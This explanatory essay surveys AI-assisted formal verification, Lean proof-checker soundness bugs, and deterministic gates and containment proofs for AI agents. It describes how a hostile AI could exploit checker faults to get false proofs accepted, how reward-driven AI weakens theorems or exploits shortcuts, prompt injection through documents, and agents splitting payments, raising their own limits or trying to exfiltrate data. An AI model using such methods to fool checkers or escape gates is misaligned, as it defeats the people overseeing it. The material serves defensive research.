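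The theorem doesn't cover many of the ways people use these libraries. It applies to single-threaded programs (those that do one thing at a time) with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It doesn't cover libraries that the program loads while running, or faulty hardware. The programs used musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with a larger version called glibc.

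*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) compares two versions of a routine that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the glibc version for one recent x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. A simple C program also runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own first line with glibc as with musl.

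Leip's team, from the security companies Zellic and V12, started in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had proved a security property for complete runs of one x86 program with glibc. The proof assumes the exact processor model in the team's test system, an operating system that always grants certain memory requests, and no outside interference with the program. It also allows the program to crash during startup.

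A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. In a few cases Anthropic went beyond ruling out crashes, and OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the compression format. This kind of proof requires a written standard, which most software lacks.

### What changes when proofs are cheap

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make verification cheap enough for ordinary software. He wrote that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. His prediction has largely come true.

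Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, give the clearest comparison with seL4. With the help of AI agents, they verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days, including the time spent building their method. If both had worked on it full-time, that would be less than seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The comparison is rough because the two teams proved different things. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment, but it doesn't yet show that one program can't learn another's secrets.

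The proof also has about 240 lines for every line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. People need to read the theorem, but not the proof. Part of the theorem is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can respond only with "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the kernel in a simulator to confirm that it does print something.

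They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical model of RISC-V processors, which their proof assumes is correct. Their work therefore improved the model, though it could contain other errors.

As proofs take less time, choosing and checking the specification becomes a larger share of the work. Suppose a team spends one month on a specification and 19 months on the proof. If AI makes the proof 100 times faster, the project takes 1.19 months, and the specification's share rises from 5% to 84%. Something like this happened with xv6, where Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed much of the structure and many of the intermediate specifications themselves. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

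The obvious next step is to have AI write the specifications too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect evidence that this goes wrong in ways a proof checker can't detect. In one study, researchers gave a language model a false statement to translate into Lean:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. The model translated the false statement that the answer is 51 into Lean, but made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem would be true whatever answer it gave. A person who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would conclude that 51 was right. One good defence is to require at least one example in which all of the theorem's assumptions hold.

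A specification can also describe the wrong program. Another team asked Claude for a model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data consistent using a method called Raft. Claude produced essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Such specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100% for correct grammar but only about 46% for matching the real code. Proofs about compiled programs avoid this mistake because they cover the exact bytes the computer will run, but they can still prove the wrong property.

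Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI rewarded for finishing a proof can succeed by weakening the theorem. Experts who had to spend years on a proof had good reason to check first that the theorem was worth proving, but people using an AI that finishes in an afternoon have much less reason to check. It is safest for people to settle on the theorem before the AI starts and to review any later change to it.

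### What "formally verified" means

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and name the verified properties instead. For lean-zip, this would mean saying that decompression reverses compression for data under one gigabyte, assuming a correct runtime.

Keles is optimistic about formal verification but complains that proofs are harder for outsiders to judge than bug reports. A bug report can include the input that causes the bug, and anyone can try it. To judge a proof, somebody has to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof tools, and an error in any of them can make the claim worthless.

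The loose use of "formally verified" used to do less harm. When people called seL4 formally verified, they could assume that its developers had proved something substantial, because the work took years and their reputations depended on it. Other researchers also reviewed the results and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and the same few experts can't review all of it. He therefore wants developers who make this claim to list what they proved, what they didn't, and what they trusted. He notes that Anthropic and Theorem published such limits, as did Google DeepMind when it announced proofs about the messaging app Signal.

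He also doubts that better tools will eventually cover everything. He compares software to a car. The engine has precise requirements, as a database does, but no formula describes a good seat or a good user interface. The more closely software involves people, the harder it is to define what would make it correct. A rule that an AI must never harm anyone is therefore much harder to define than seL4's precise rules about memory.

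Publishing a list of assumptions takes little work, and seL4's list was useful when Spectre appeared. But the list has to be accurate, and one maintained by hand can stop matching the proofs, as Cryspen's status table apparently did. It would be better for the proof tool to generate the list on every run, including every module it skipped and every statement it accepted without proof. People would still have to supply the assumptions about hardware and about what users want.

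## When the proof checker is wrong

The theorems about seL4, lean-zip and Anthropic's 123 libraries all depend on a proof checker, a program that decides whether a proof is valid. A faulty checker can accept a proof of something false. This happened in July 2026, when Lean's checker accepted a bogus solution to a famous problem about whole numbers.

### How a kernel checks a proof

A proof checker applies a small set of rules. One lets you conclude Q from "P" and "if P then Q". In Lean, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and every proof has a type, which is the statement it proves. Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, checks each use of this rule by comparing the type the function needs with the type of the proof it receives. If they match, the result is a proof of Q; otherwise, the kernel rejects the whole argument. A long proof contains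 a huge number of such steps, and the kernel checks all of them.

The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who found it or how. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told mathematicians in the talk *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that "you only need to trust the small kernel". People can therefore rely on proofs that nobody has read. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days. Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the blog Xena to look at it. The Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematician's own computer ran out of memory,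 and that just compiling the proof took a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

### Why one false proof is enough

A single accepted proof of a false statement can make every result from a proof checker doubtful, because anything follows from a contradiction, whereas an error in most programs spoils only some of their results. If the kernel has accepted proofs of both P and not-P, any statement Q follows. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. But not-P rules out P, so Q must be true.

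If a flaw in the proof checker lets an attacker prove a contradiction, the attacker can use it to prove any statement, such as that an insulin pump never takes the patient's blood sugar below 70, even if the pump delivers ten units every hour. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to run any program that comes with a valid proof, the attacker could reuse the same contradiction for every dangerous program.

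Lean has a built-in statement called False, which should have no proof, so engineers demonstrate a fault of this kind by proving False. Proofs that don't use the fault are still correct. Once engineers repair the checker, anyone can rerun it on old proofs to see which still pass.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and keep repeating one step. If the number is even, you halve it, and if it is odd, you multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

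On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps marked for later completion, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a short proof of False and reported it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, says that the Lean team had a fix ready one hour after the report.

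The two checkers had unrelated faults. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda checked that part, but its old version lacked a different check. Both accepted the proof because the part the kernel ignored contained something that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the official kernel's fault made this kind of combination possible.

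Another user had independently reported the fault in nanoda, and its developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so anyone with the current version was protected. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both faults were discovered in the same month because AI models had become good enough to find them.

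A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design, so its separate code gave users no extra protection against the fault.

### Other faults in 2026

In March 2026, researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, with hints from experts, to look for ways to prove False. They found seven in Rocq, the proof language that Anthropic later used for its library proofs, and none in Lean's official kernel. The Lean result was encouraging, but it showed only that this model had found nothing with these hints. By 22 July, Patrick Hulin had found a fault in Lean's kernel with the help of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

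Hulin's fault was less serious than Kumar's. An attacker could exploit it only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. For proofs from strangers, Lean's developers recommend Comparator, a tool that takes the theorem's statement from a trusted file and checks the exported proof separately from the stranger's code. Comparator protected against Hulin's fault but not Kumar's.

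In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean displayed as correct. The flaw this time was outside the kernel. Lean lets users settle a long calculation by compiling it, running it and accepting the answer, which means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that one text-handling function, when compiled, gave a different answer from its logical definition. The two answers contradicted each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

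A careful reader could have noticed the problem, because Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and here the list included the compiled calculation. A safety system could reject every proof that relies on a compiled calculation. This rule would not have stopped Kumar's proof, because the fault was in the kernel itself.

### Can a superintelligence prove a falsehood?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. This claim is well supported for the logic itself. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that careless reasoning about sets leads to a contradiction, and the type theory behind Lean avoids the contradiction by rejecting the expressions that cause it as ungrammatical. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates a logic of this kind into standard set theory with some additional axioms. A contradiction in that logic would therefore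 imply one in the extended set theory, where mathematicians have never found any.

Mathematicians can't absolutely rule out a contradiction in the logic a proof checker uses, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this strength can't prove its own consistency. But such a contradiction is far less likely than an ordinary programming mistake in the checker.

The checker is a program, and its soundness is a property of that program. If V is the set of files that contain valid proofs and A is the set of files the program accepts, soundness requires

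A ⊆ V.

The checker accepted Kumar's file even though it did not contain a valid proof. De Moura therefore describes the fault as "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". Tegmark and Omohundro are right that intelligence can't make an invalid proof valid. But it does help an attacker find an invalid proof that the checker accepts, which is all the attacker needs.

### Two checkers against chance and against an attacker

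The obvious defence is to use more than one checker. Let A and B now stand for two checkers, and consider a mistaken proof that nobody designed to deceive them. The chance that both accept it is

P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A does).

If two checkers, A and B, each wrongly accept one mistaken proof in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both accept one in a million. If B's programmers copied enough of A's design that B repeats a tenth of A's errors, both accept one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

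The checkers are public, so an attacker can test proofs privately and submit only one that works. If one random attempt in a million fools both checkers, three million attempts give a 95% chance of success. An attacker who can study the checkers separately needs far fewer. Finding a fault might take about 1,000 attempts per checker, or 2,000 in total, and a proof like Kumar's can then exploit both faults.

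Protection against such an attacker depends on the chance that each checker contains a fault the attacker can find. If that chance is 20% for each of two checkers, and independent, there is a 4% chance that both do. This is an upper limit on the chance of fooling both, because it may be impossible to exploit the two faults in one proof, but it is 40,000 times the one in a million that applied to accidental errors. More capable AI also raises the chance for every checker at once. The chance that five checkers all have a fault the attacker can find is about 1 in 3,000 at 20% each, but rises to 59% at 90% each.

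Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. Lean stores complete proofs so that such checkers can verify them, which takes a lot of memory. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

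Two days later de Moura answered that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. Selsam was looking for mistakes, so Paulson could still say that no second checker had stopped a false proof somebody was relying on. But the results do show that nanoda's faults mostly differ from the kernel's. The Lean Language Reference also mentions faults that got past Comparator unless the user ran an external checker too.

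### Smaller kernels and verified kernels

Paulson would rather put less in the kernel. Mathematicians often use recursive definitions, in which later cases refer back to earlier ones. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for these, and Kumar's fault was in a complicated part of those rules. HOL Light, a proof assistant with a much smaller kernel, derives such definitions from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction. Paulson admits the derivations are tedious, "like breaking rocks", but they only need to be done once.

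His preferred systems don't need stored proofs either. They let only the kernel's functions create an object of the type "theorem", so other code in the program can't forge one. De Moura values stored proofs because the kernel can check them in a separate process from the code that produced them. This seems an important advantage when a proof comes from a hostile AI, because the recipient can treat the proof as data and never has to run the AI's program. A small kernel that reads stored proofs would have both advantages. Metamath, the proof language that Tegmark and Omohundro use as an example, works roughly like this.

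Engineers can also verify the checker. Paulson calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, the ultimate choice for people who mainly care about soundness. Lean had nothing comparable in July, because the work to verify lean4lean hadn't yet reached the part with the shared fault. De Moura says finishing that work would have exposed the fault.

Lean had a verified checker by October. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), also by de Moura, introduces con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, a mathematical structure in which all of it is true. No structure makes False true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False if set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. It also executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking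 Lean's main mathematical library.

The proof assumes that Lean's compiler and runtime are correct, but the attack on lean-zip had already exposed a fault in that runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. An error in Lean's runtime is unlikely to recur in Rust's, so running both programs guards against it. Both programs would still share any error in the theorem about that method. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. This is slightly circular, but users can recheck the proof with other kernels.

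Lean now includes four additional checkers, and a single command runs all of them. De Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

### Mathematicians and hostile provers

These faults rarely threaten ordinary mathematics. Triggering most of the ones in Lean's kernel required a program that bypassed Lean's normal checks on what users write, and a mathematician trying to prove a theorem has no reason to write one. Experts are also likely to check a sensational result. A more common problem is that the Lean code proves something other than what people think it does. Xena reports that, of 290 OpenAI theorems published with Lean code in October 2026, the code for around 38 didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

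When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers in Lean's public collection. He says he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to.

De Moura is more worried about the future. In his May talk, he called the kernel's soundness "essential for AI safety" and warned that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding success, produces agents that exploit every shortcut. If an agent's reward depends on Lean accepting a proof, a fault in Lean is one of those shortcuts.

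Two formal-methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will fool people. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Max predicts that within a year one will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds the flaw. Thomas also expects AI models to find more faults and cheat, but thinks experts will notice sooner. For example, rewriting the bad definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code immediately produces an error. Thomas worries more about a small trick inside an enormous proof, since AI can easily write 100 million lines.

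A device that runs any program with an accepted proof might act within seconds, leaving experts no time to examine the proof. An attacker would choose an unremarkable theorem instead of a famous conjecture. Quick repairs also help much less here. The Lean team's hour-long repair started only when Gopinathan reported the fault, three days after Kumar had published the proof, and a hostile AI wouldn't publish anything. Although repairing the checker afterwards would block the next attack, it wouldn't reverse an overdose already given.

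The designers of such a device have one advantage over mathematicians because they can restrict which proofs they accept. They can set a maximum length and require a much simpler logic than Lean's. The proof of the insulin rule needs only arithmetic and an argument that each step preserves an invariant, so its checker could leave out the elaborate definitions that Kumar's proof exploited.

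## Gates that check the actions of AI agents

A device that runs AI-written programs needs a proof for each program, but a simpler check, called a gate, could be enough for most AI agents. An agent is a language model that requests actions one after another through tools such as an email account, a booking system or a bank's payment service. A gate is a program that compares each request with fixed rules before the action happens, and the AI doesn't have to supply a proof.

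### Propose, decide, execute

The usual design has three steps, as Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe it:

1. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, choosing from a finite list of action types. "Send email", for example, comes with a recipient, a subject and a body.
2. A deterministic program that contains no language model checks the proposal against the rules. It can also use the context, such as who the user is and how confidential the data is.
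3. If the rules permit the action, another trusted program turns it into a real command and runs it. The model never issues the command itself.

The second step excludes language models because they process their instructions and documents as a single stream of text. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document, the model may follow it. Training makes this rarer, but Bhattarai and Vu argue that it can never guarantee that the model will separate its instructions from the documents, because nothing in the stream proves where a piece of text came from. The gate applies its rules only to the action, not to the model's explanation of it, so persuasive text has no effect on the decision.

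Let 𝒜 be the list of action types and σ the function that returns "allow" or "deny". Bhattarai and Vu's theorem is that if σ is correctly implemented and every action goes through the gate, then whatever the model outputs,

an action a runs only if a ∈ 𝒜 and σ(a, parameters, context) = allow.

The proof follows almost immediately from the fact that the third step runs only what the second step has allowed. Building a system that meets the theorem's conditions is the hard part. Bhattarai and Vu describe the result as "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee about the LLM" (large language model). The model can still suggest forbidden actions, and it can do harm with permitted ones, for example by sending a harmful email when the user's agent is allowed to send email.

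### A payment rule and what it misses

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its bills, and the gate's only rule is that no transfer may exceed $1,000. The gate would permit twenty transfers of $900, or $18,000 in total, because it checks each transfer separately.

A limit on the daily total solves this, but the gate now has to remember what the agent has already paid. If T is today's total so far and x is the next transfer, the new gate permits the transfer only if

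x ≤ 1,000 and T + x ≤ 5,000.

Five transfers of $900 bring the total to $4,500. A sixth would bring it to $5,400, so the gate refuses.

Suppose a fraudster sends the company a convincing invoice for $900, and the agent pays it. Both rules permit the payment, so the gate has worked as specified. The payment is harmful because the invoice is fake, but neither rule depends on whether an invoice is real. The company could permit payments only to approved suppliers, but then a person has to decide whom to approve, and honest new suppliers have to wait. The daily limit is still useful because it caps the company's losses at $5,000 a day.

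### Proving that a limit holds over many steps

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, prove that a gate can enforce a running limit of this kind. Their model of the system consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the next state after each action, a starting state and a set of rules. In their payment test, the state is

(o, ℓ, p),

where o is the money sent so far, ℓ is the daily limit and p is the agent's privilege level. It starts at (0, 500, 1), with the money in Chinese yuan. The rules are

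o ≤ ℓ

if ℓ ≠ 500, then p ≥ 10.

The second rule means that an agent with low privileges can't raise its own limit. A transfer of amount a changes o to o + a, and a change of limit replaces ℓ.

Before each action, the gate passes the current state, the proposed action and the rules to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Suppose the agent has sent 350 yuan and proposes to send another 300. The total would be 650, but the rules limit it to 500. These conditions can't both be true, so the gate blocks the transfer.

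The proof is by induction, like the one for the insulin pump. The starting state obeys the rules. Suppose the state after k actions obeys them. If the gate blocks the next action, the state doesn't change, so it still obeys the rules. If the gate permits the action, the solver has found that the next state is consistent with the rules. Being consistent with a rule is usually weaker than obeying it, but here the gate has the value of every number involved, so only one next state is possible, and it must obey the rules. The rules therefore hold after any number of actions.

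The proof assumes that the AI cannot alter the rules or the solver, or act without going through the gate. It also assumes what Wu and colleagues call "structured intent fidelity", which means that when an action runs, it changes the world exactly as the formula says and has no other effects. Despite the name, this doesn't require the gate to understand what the agent is trying to do. If the bank charged a fee of 20 yuan that the formula left out, an agent that had sent 350 yuan could send another 150. The company would then have spent 520 yuan, while the gate's total would be 500. Wu and colleagues keep the list of actions short so that people can check by hand how each one is translated into a formula. They consider faithful translation an unsolved problem for agents with a wider range of actions.

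The gate was tested on 90 payment tasks. In 30 of them the agent tried to split a forbidden payment into smaller ones, in 30 it tried to change the limit or its own privileges, and 30 were legitimate. With five AI models, the gate stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate payment. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. With four of the five models, a simpler gate that checked each action separately stopped half of the attacks. A language model acting as the judge stopped between 43% and 100% of them, depending on the model.

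Each check took 0.44 milliseconds on average, counting only the solver's work. The language model took about 15 seconds, including the time to write out its answer, so the two figures are not quite comparable. But even a much slower solver would add little to the time an agent needs to produce its next request.

These tests cover a small range. A script generated all 90 tasks from one payment system with a handful of actions. The only other test was a single case in a simulated company network, in which an agent spent 12 rounds trying to take confidential data to the public internet. The gate let the agent read the data on the internal network, but then marked the session and blocked it from connecting to the internet. The agent eventually gave up.

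The attacks in the payment tests tried to break rules that the gate already had. If the theorem applies, it predicts zero successful attacks, so the tests mainly check that the software matches the theory. They provide little evidence about harmful actions that no rule forbids. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that an agent could exploit a missing rule while remaining "mathematically compliant".

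### Treating the AI as an arbitrary source of actions

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a similar proof, checked by computer, for software that people can run. It covers the core of PocketFlow, a small agent framework, which is the software that takes a model's output and calls the tools. The proof is written in the language Dafny and represents the AI as a function with no code inside. It specifies only the type of action the function returns, so Dafny has to prove that the framework follows the policy for every possible action in every possible order. The proof assumes nothing about the AI's training, intelligence or motives, so it still applies if the operator replaces the model with a far more capable one.

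The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. M is a simple model of how it should behave, and I is a detailed model of how it works. In either one, a step starts from a state s, takes an action a from the AI, produces an event e and ends in a new state s′. The event is an outside effect, such as reading a file, or no effect if the framework rejects the action. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) says whether the step is acceptable. The proof has to establish that:

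- M and I start in matching states
- whenever they are in matching states and I takes a step, M can take a matching step on the same action
- if M's step satisfies its policy, then the matching step of I satisfies the policy for I.

By the theorem, if M satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, so does I. For any run of I, one can build a run of M from the same actions, step by step. Every step of M's run satisfies the policy because M satisfies it for all sequences, so every step of I's run does too. The seL4 team used the same kind of argument to show that their kernel's code does only what its specification allows.

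PocketFlow's policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, use only the tools on an approved list, and take only a fixed number of steps. The verified version offers the AI just four kinds of action, which makes the theorem much more useful. If one of the permitted actions were "run any command", the theorem could show only that the agent had run a command, not what the command did. Moon and Varshney conclude that safety depends heavily on how few powers the framework's designers give the agent.

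The guarantee for a deployed system also relies on "effect exclusivity", the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. The proof does not cover bugs in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware, and lean-zip's testers found a bug of this kind beneath verified code, in Lean's runtime. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage if something below the gate fails.

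The trusted base contains the policy, the definitions of which states and events match, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the AI's raw text into a typed action, but not the AI itself. The theorem applies to the detailed model I rather than the running Python program, and that model omits timing and concurrent operations.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has strengthened the objection that a sufficiently capable AI will always find a weakness in its container. Researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities respond in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that the container in that case did not check everything, because a shared service could act on the agents' behalf. They don't think the break-in shows that containment can't work, but admit that a complete boundary is difficult to build, especially around large general-purpose services.

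If an operator tightens a gate's explicit rules by removing actions from the permitted set, and changes nothing else, the gate still blocks everything it blocked before. Retraining a model gives no such assurance, because training that fixes one unwanted behaviour can bring back another.

### Specifications that forbid nothing

Moon and Varshney had AI models write most of the specification and the proof. An AI with access to a program's code may write a specification that just describes what the code does, which makes the proof worthless. To prevent this, they gave the AI that wrote the safety property the list of possible actions and a template, but not the code.

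The specification then had to pass three tests before the final proof attempt:

- Dafny must be able to read it and find no type errors.
- The proof must fail when software strips the invariant of nearly all its content and empties the supporting arguments. If Dafny still accepts the proof, the specification demanded nothing.
- The proof must fail when an AI inserts a plausible mistake into it.

Moon and Varshney ran the process on two example agents, with and without hiding the code. All four runs passed every test and Dafny accepted every proof, but one of the specifications was partly empty.

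The second agent looked up documents to answer questions, and the template had no field for this kind of access. When the AI could see the code, it noticed the mismatch and left the nearest field blank. A rule such as "every recorded file is in the permitted folder" is always true if no files are recorded. The tests missed the problem because they examined a different part of the proof. When the AI couldn't see the code, it used the existing field to represent the new kind of access, so the rule still had something to apply to.

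Moon and Varshney propose an additional test, which checks that every safety rule applies to at least one situation the system can reach. An engineer could test the payment gate similarly, by checking that the rule permits at least one possible transfer and refuses at least one other.

### Do gates make agents less useful?

A gate that blocks every action is perfectly safe but otherwise useless. Bhattarai and Vu suggest that a good gate should wrongly block less than 5% of the time and reduce an agent's task success by less than 10%. In two experiments, however, gates increased task success.

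*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested customer-service agents at a simulated airline. The airline's tools carry out any properly written request, including ones that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the agent left the booking records wrong and no tool reported an error. Reddy and colleagues added four gates that compared each proposed change with the records and the policy. The success rate of GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and the improvement was almost the same in a repeat with 750 runs. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody repeated that test.

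Success rose because a task counts as failed if the final records are wrong. A forbidden cancellation makes them wrong, but if the gate blocks it, the agent can still complete the task correctly. Part of the improvement may also come from the message that explains each refusal, but Reddy and colleagues didn't test the message's effect separately.

Nearly all the benefit came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 requests, all correctly. In one task, the customer lied to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, because the gate relied on the booking record, not the customer's account. Without the gates, agents did so in at most one run in 16. The gate for baggage rules blocked 42 requests, 40 of them wrongly.

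Gates also help less when the tools already enforce the policy. In a simulated shop with such tools, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, over 64 runs. This difference could be due to chance, but Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a faulty gate that blocked requests the agent had already corrected.

A blocked agent may also get stuck. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan, which Dafny checks against the rules before the agent acts. A gate then checks each action as it happens. If the gate blocks an action, the plan shows the agent what it can do instead.

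Checking an agent's plan also helps with rules about what must happen later, such as reading a file back after changing it, because a gate can refuse an action but can't make the agent perform one. But checking the plan isn't enough, because the agent may not follow it. In 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 12 times when its plans were checked but there was no gate, and never when both were in place.

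He and colleagues compared four models on 207 tasks. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, were:

| Test | Tasks | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria, no rule broken | Completed with Soteria, no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

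Soteria had no violations with any model, as a working gate should, since the experiment counted violations of the same rules that the gate enforced. The increase in completed tasks is more surprising, and the plans probably contributed a lot to it. On average, Soteria's rate of success without violations was 1.7 times that of the best alternative.

In the tests with files and documents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it, if tasks in which the agent broke rules are counted. Haiku's share fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. GPT-5.4-mini completed the same share either way, and Gemini 3 Flash completed slightly more with Soteria. Planning raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from about 32 to 80 cents because the agent wrote a new plan each time the customer replied. In the files test, where one plan was enough, the cost fell by more than half.

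### Translating policies into rules

Organisations write their policies in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them, usually into a policy language, before a gate can use them. Policy languages are deliberately much less powerful than general-purpose programming languages.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a language originally designed for database queries. One of their rules is, in slightly simplified form,

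deny(a) if external(a) and tainted(a) and secret(a).

An action is external if it sends something outside the organisation. It is tainted if it depends on untrusted input, directly or through earlier steps, and secret if it depends on confidential data in the same way. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the organisation. The gate blocks the email because it depends on both the supplier's document, which is untrusted, and the confidential file. The gate would permit an email based only on a public document.

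A check in basic Datalog on a finite set of facts always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't prevent the gate from giving an answer. But that answer is only as reliable as the policy and facts that people supply. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy matches what the user wants and that the facts about each action are true.

The facts a gate relies on can come from an AI. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues' *ActGov* (2026), a language model drafts the rules, and administrators deploy them only after a solver has shown that no combination of facts would lead them to violate a stated safety requirement. But when the agent is running, a language model still supplies some of the facts, such as whether a detail in a request came from an untrusted source. If that model, like the insulin pump's sensor, supplies false information, the gate can apply a correct rule and still permit the wrong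 action.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used AI to translate a policy into Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon. The policy has 88 rules for agents that handle medical records, and other researchers had already coded 23 of those rules by hand. Ordinary software checked the translation for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect. It couldn't check whether each rule meant the same as the original sentence, so Mondl and colleagues had another language model judge that.

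They then applied the rules to recordings of agents. On ordinary, non-malicious tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the handwritten ones. It could equally mean that the gate would make the agent nearly useless, and they didn't measure usefulness. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before writing anything. A live agent might have complied after being refused, but the recorded runs couldn't change in response. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch the protection off entirely if the rules are too strict.

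Human review helps, but it also misses errors. For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules and people then compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three tests and produced 24 to 41 rules per test. When He and colleagues later examined the results, they still found rules that were wrong or missing. Checking a translation seems to also require running the gate on real tasks.

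### Can a rule define "harmful"?

Some policies may have no correct translation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that formal policy languages cannot express rules such as "do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions", because what counts as sensitive or harmful depends on the context. An address may be public on a company's website but sensitive in a patient's file. The range of possible actions is also open-ended, because agents combine tools in new ways and visit websites that nobody listed in advance.

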